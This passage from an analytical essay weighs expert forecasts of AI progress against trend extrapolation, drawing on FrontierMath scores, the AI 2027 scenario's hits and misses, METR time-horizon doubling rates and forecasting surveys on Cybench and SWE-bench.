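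The test's starting date was deliberately the worst possible one, so a trend's typical error should be smaller. But people most want a forecast when something new is about to happen, and a trend can't predict it. The test also included no experts, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

FrontierMath allows an informal comparison. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to the 19% that LEAP panellists saw in summer 2025. An analyst could have fitted a logistic curve to those two scores and compared it with the panel's forecasts.

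| | Median expert | Logistic trend | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% | 56% | 40% |
| September 2026 | about 40% (interpolated) | 94% | 94% |
| End of 2027 | 55% | over 99% | not yet known |

The experts were closer at the end of 2025, but nine months later the trend was exactly right and the experts were more than 50 points too low. The exact match was luck, because a few correct answers make a big difference to a score near zero. If the first score had been 4% instead of 2%, the same method would have given 43% for the end of 2025 and 83% for September 2026. The 83% would still have been much closer than the experts' forecast.

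This calculation also breaks the rule that a fair test fixes its method in advance, because the curve was chosen after the results were known. Still, a logistic curve was the obvious choice for a test score. Todd says one of his mistakes in early 2025 was failing to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

### The *AI 2027* scenario

A forecaster can also expect progress to speed up more than it does, as *AI 2027* did overall. Lifland and Kokotajlo put the actual pace at 65–75% of the predicted one, with large differences between measures.

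| Measure | Scenario | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Largest company's annualized revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The scenario overestimated progress on software tests. It also underestimated revenue growth, even though its creators expected faster AI progress than almost anyone else. They found that AI was speeding up software research less than they had assumed, mainly because they had overestimated the effect at the scenario's starting point. Computing power grew mostly as predicted, although no company seemed to have done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's.

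The forecasters' grade for the 80% time horizon depends on which curve counts as their forecast. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their April 2025 model. But the graph they originally published contained an error that made growth look faster, and the horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace it showed. It seems fair to hold the forecasters to the graph because readers saw it, but the intended curve is more useful for judging their method.

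The scenario's accuracy varies even more on other measures. Naam compares it with 80% horizons for real work inside AI companies, and finds the scenario's horizons 111 times too long for OpenAI and 114 times too long for Google. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario implies. But Mowshowitz reads METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario. Both can be right, because Mowshowitz is comparing the speed of research, while Naam is comparing the length of tasks that AI can do reliably in a messy workplace.

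*AI 2027* comes closer than the other forecasts here to using many kinds of indicator, because it covers test scores, computing power, revenue, company valuations and research speed. But it is a story about one likely future and states no rule for combining those indicators into a probability, so its grade can't show what pooling adds. Ho and colleagues do combine their sources by a rule, but those sources are all test scores. None of the results in this section comes from a scored pool of the kind Eliot proposed.

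### Mathematics in 2026

Neither the experts nor the trends gave adequate warning of AI's breakthroughs in mathematics. The AI Impacts survey's date was nearly three decades too late. Anyone who sensibly extended the FrontierMath scores would have predicted about when AI would master that test, but that was not adequate warning of the breakthroughs.

FrontierMath problems have known answers, so a forecaster can't use the curve to predict when a model will start proving new results. The gap between the two turned out to be very short, although Todd's guess that it would be considerable was reasonable. By the time OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, in September 2026, the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

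The broad capability index also gave no special signal of the extraordinary change in what AI could do. GPT-6 Astra scored only four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, about three months of progress at the recent rate. Its score of 170 on the mathematics index was a record, as Lee notes, but a reader could not have predicted new theorems from it without knowing that AI systems scoring around that level could prove them.

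That is a serious problem for predicting AGI from trends. If open problems in mathematics had a threshold that nobody could identify beforehand, other kinds of work may have one too. Their thresholds could also be further away than they look, as is apparently true of the office tasks on which leading models still fall short of professional standards.

### The choice of period

In August 2025, a forecaster could have defended at least three doubling times for METR's 50% horizon. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the slowest rate gives about 12 hours at the end of 2026 and the fastest about 30. People naturally remember the trend that worked, so anyone who now says that "the trend" beat the experts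 has to specify which one.

Which forecasts look right also depends on when they are checked. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that models might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but they reached just over two hours. At that point, people who had expected rapid acceleration looked wrong. A commenter on tdo's post took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the *AI 2027* graph, which showed four hours by the end of the year. He couldn't see how any model would achieve an eightfold increase in 2025. None did, but Mythos Preview came close the following spring.

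Most of the comparisons come from a period in which progress was speeding up, so they favour whoever predicted the most growth. They are also far from independent. Reasoning models raised test scores, lengthened time horizons and probably helped to sell subscriptions, so a forecaster who foresaw reasoning models would have done well on all three. Ho and colleagues' October 2025 forecast, which extends their trend to a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028, will be a fairer test of their method.

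### Experts who already use trends

Many experts start from a trend and adjust it, so their forecasts are not fully separate from trend lines. In January 2026, Cotra forecast METR's longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The best model could then do five-hour tasks, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and she gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

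By early March, she thought her forecast was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Her adjustment was in the right direction but too small. METR's 131-day doubling time would have given about 32 hours, and its 89-day doubling time about 77.

Other adjustments made forecasts worse. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the computer security test Cybench was 20 points too low. Epoch AI read respondents' reasons and suspects that many said the test was hard instead of extending the existing trend. Many also expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores, because these might suggest that their models were good at hacking.

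On SWE-bench Verified, respondents made the opposite error and overestimated the score. They expected companies to train hard for the test, and noted that scores often rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were right and is slightly puzzled by the result. A formula based on the same curve might well have overestimated the score too.

A more useful test would ask experts what number the trend alone implies and what number they expect after further thought. If the second number is regularly closer to the result, their judgement improves the forecast. Otherwise, a forecaster would do better to use the trend alone. Current surveys mostly ask for just the final number, so researchers have to guess from the written reasons how respondents reached it.

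Experts may add most where there is no trend to adjust. As CMCC points out, they are often the only source of forecasts for a new technology, because nobody has collected data on it yet. METR's November update included tasks that depend on judgement, and in one of them, according to Newsroom America, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One such result gives no growth rate, so anyone forecasting when models will catch up on these tasks must either assume that judgement improves as fast as programming has or ask an expert who understands why it might not.
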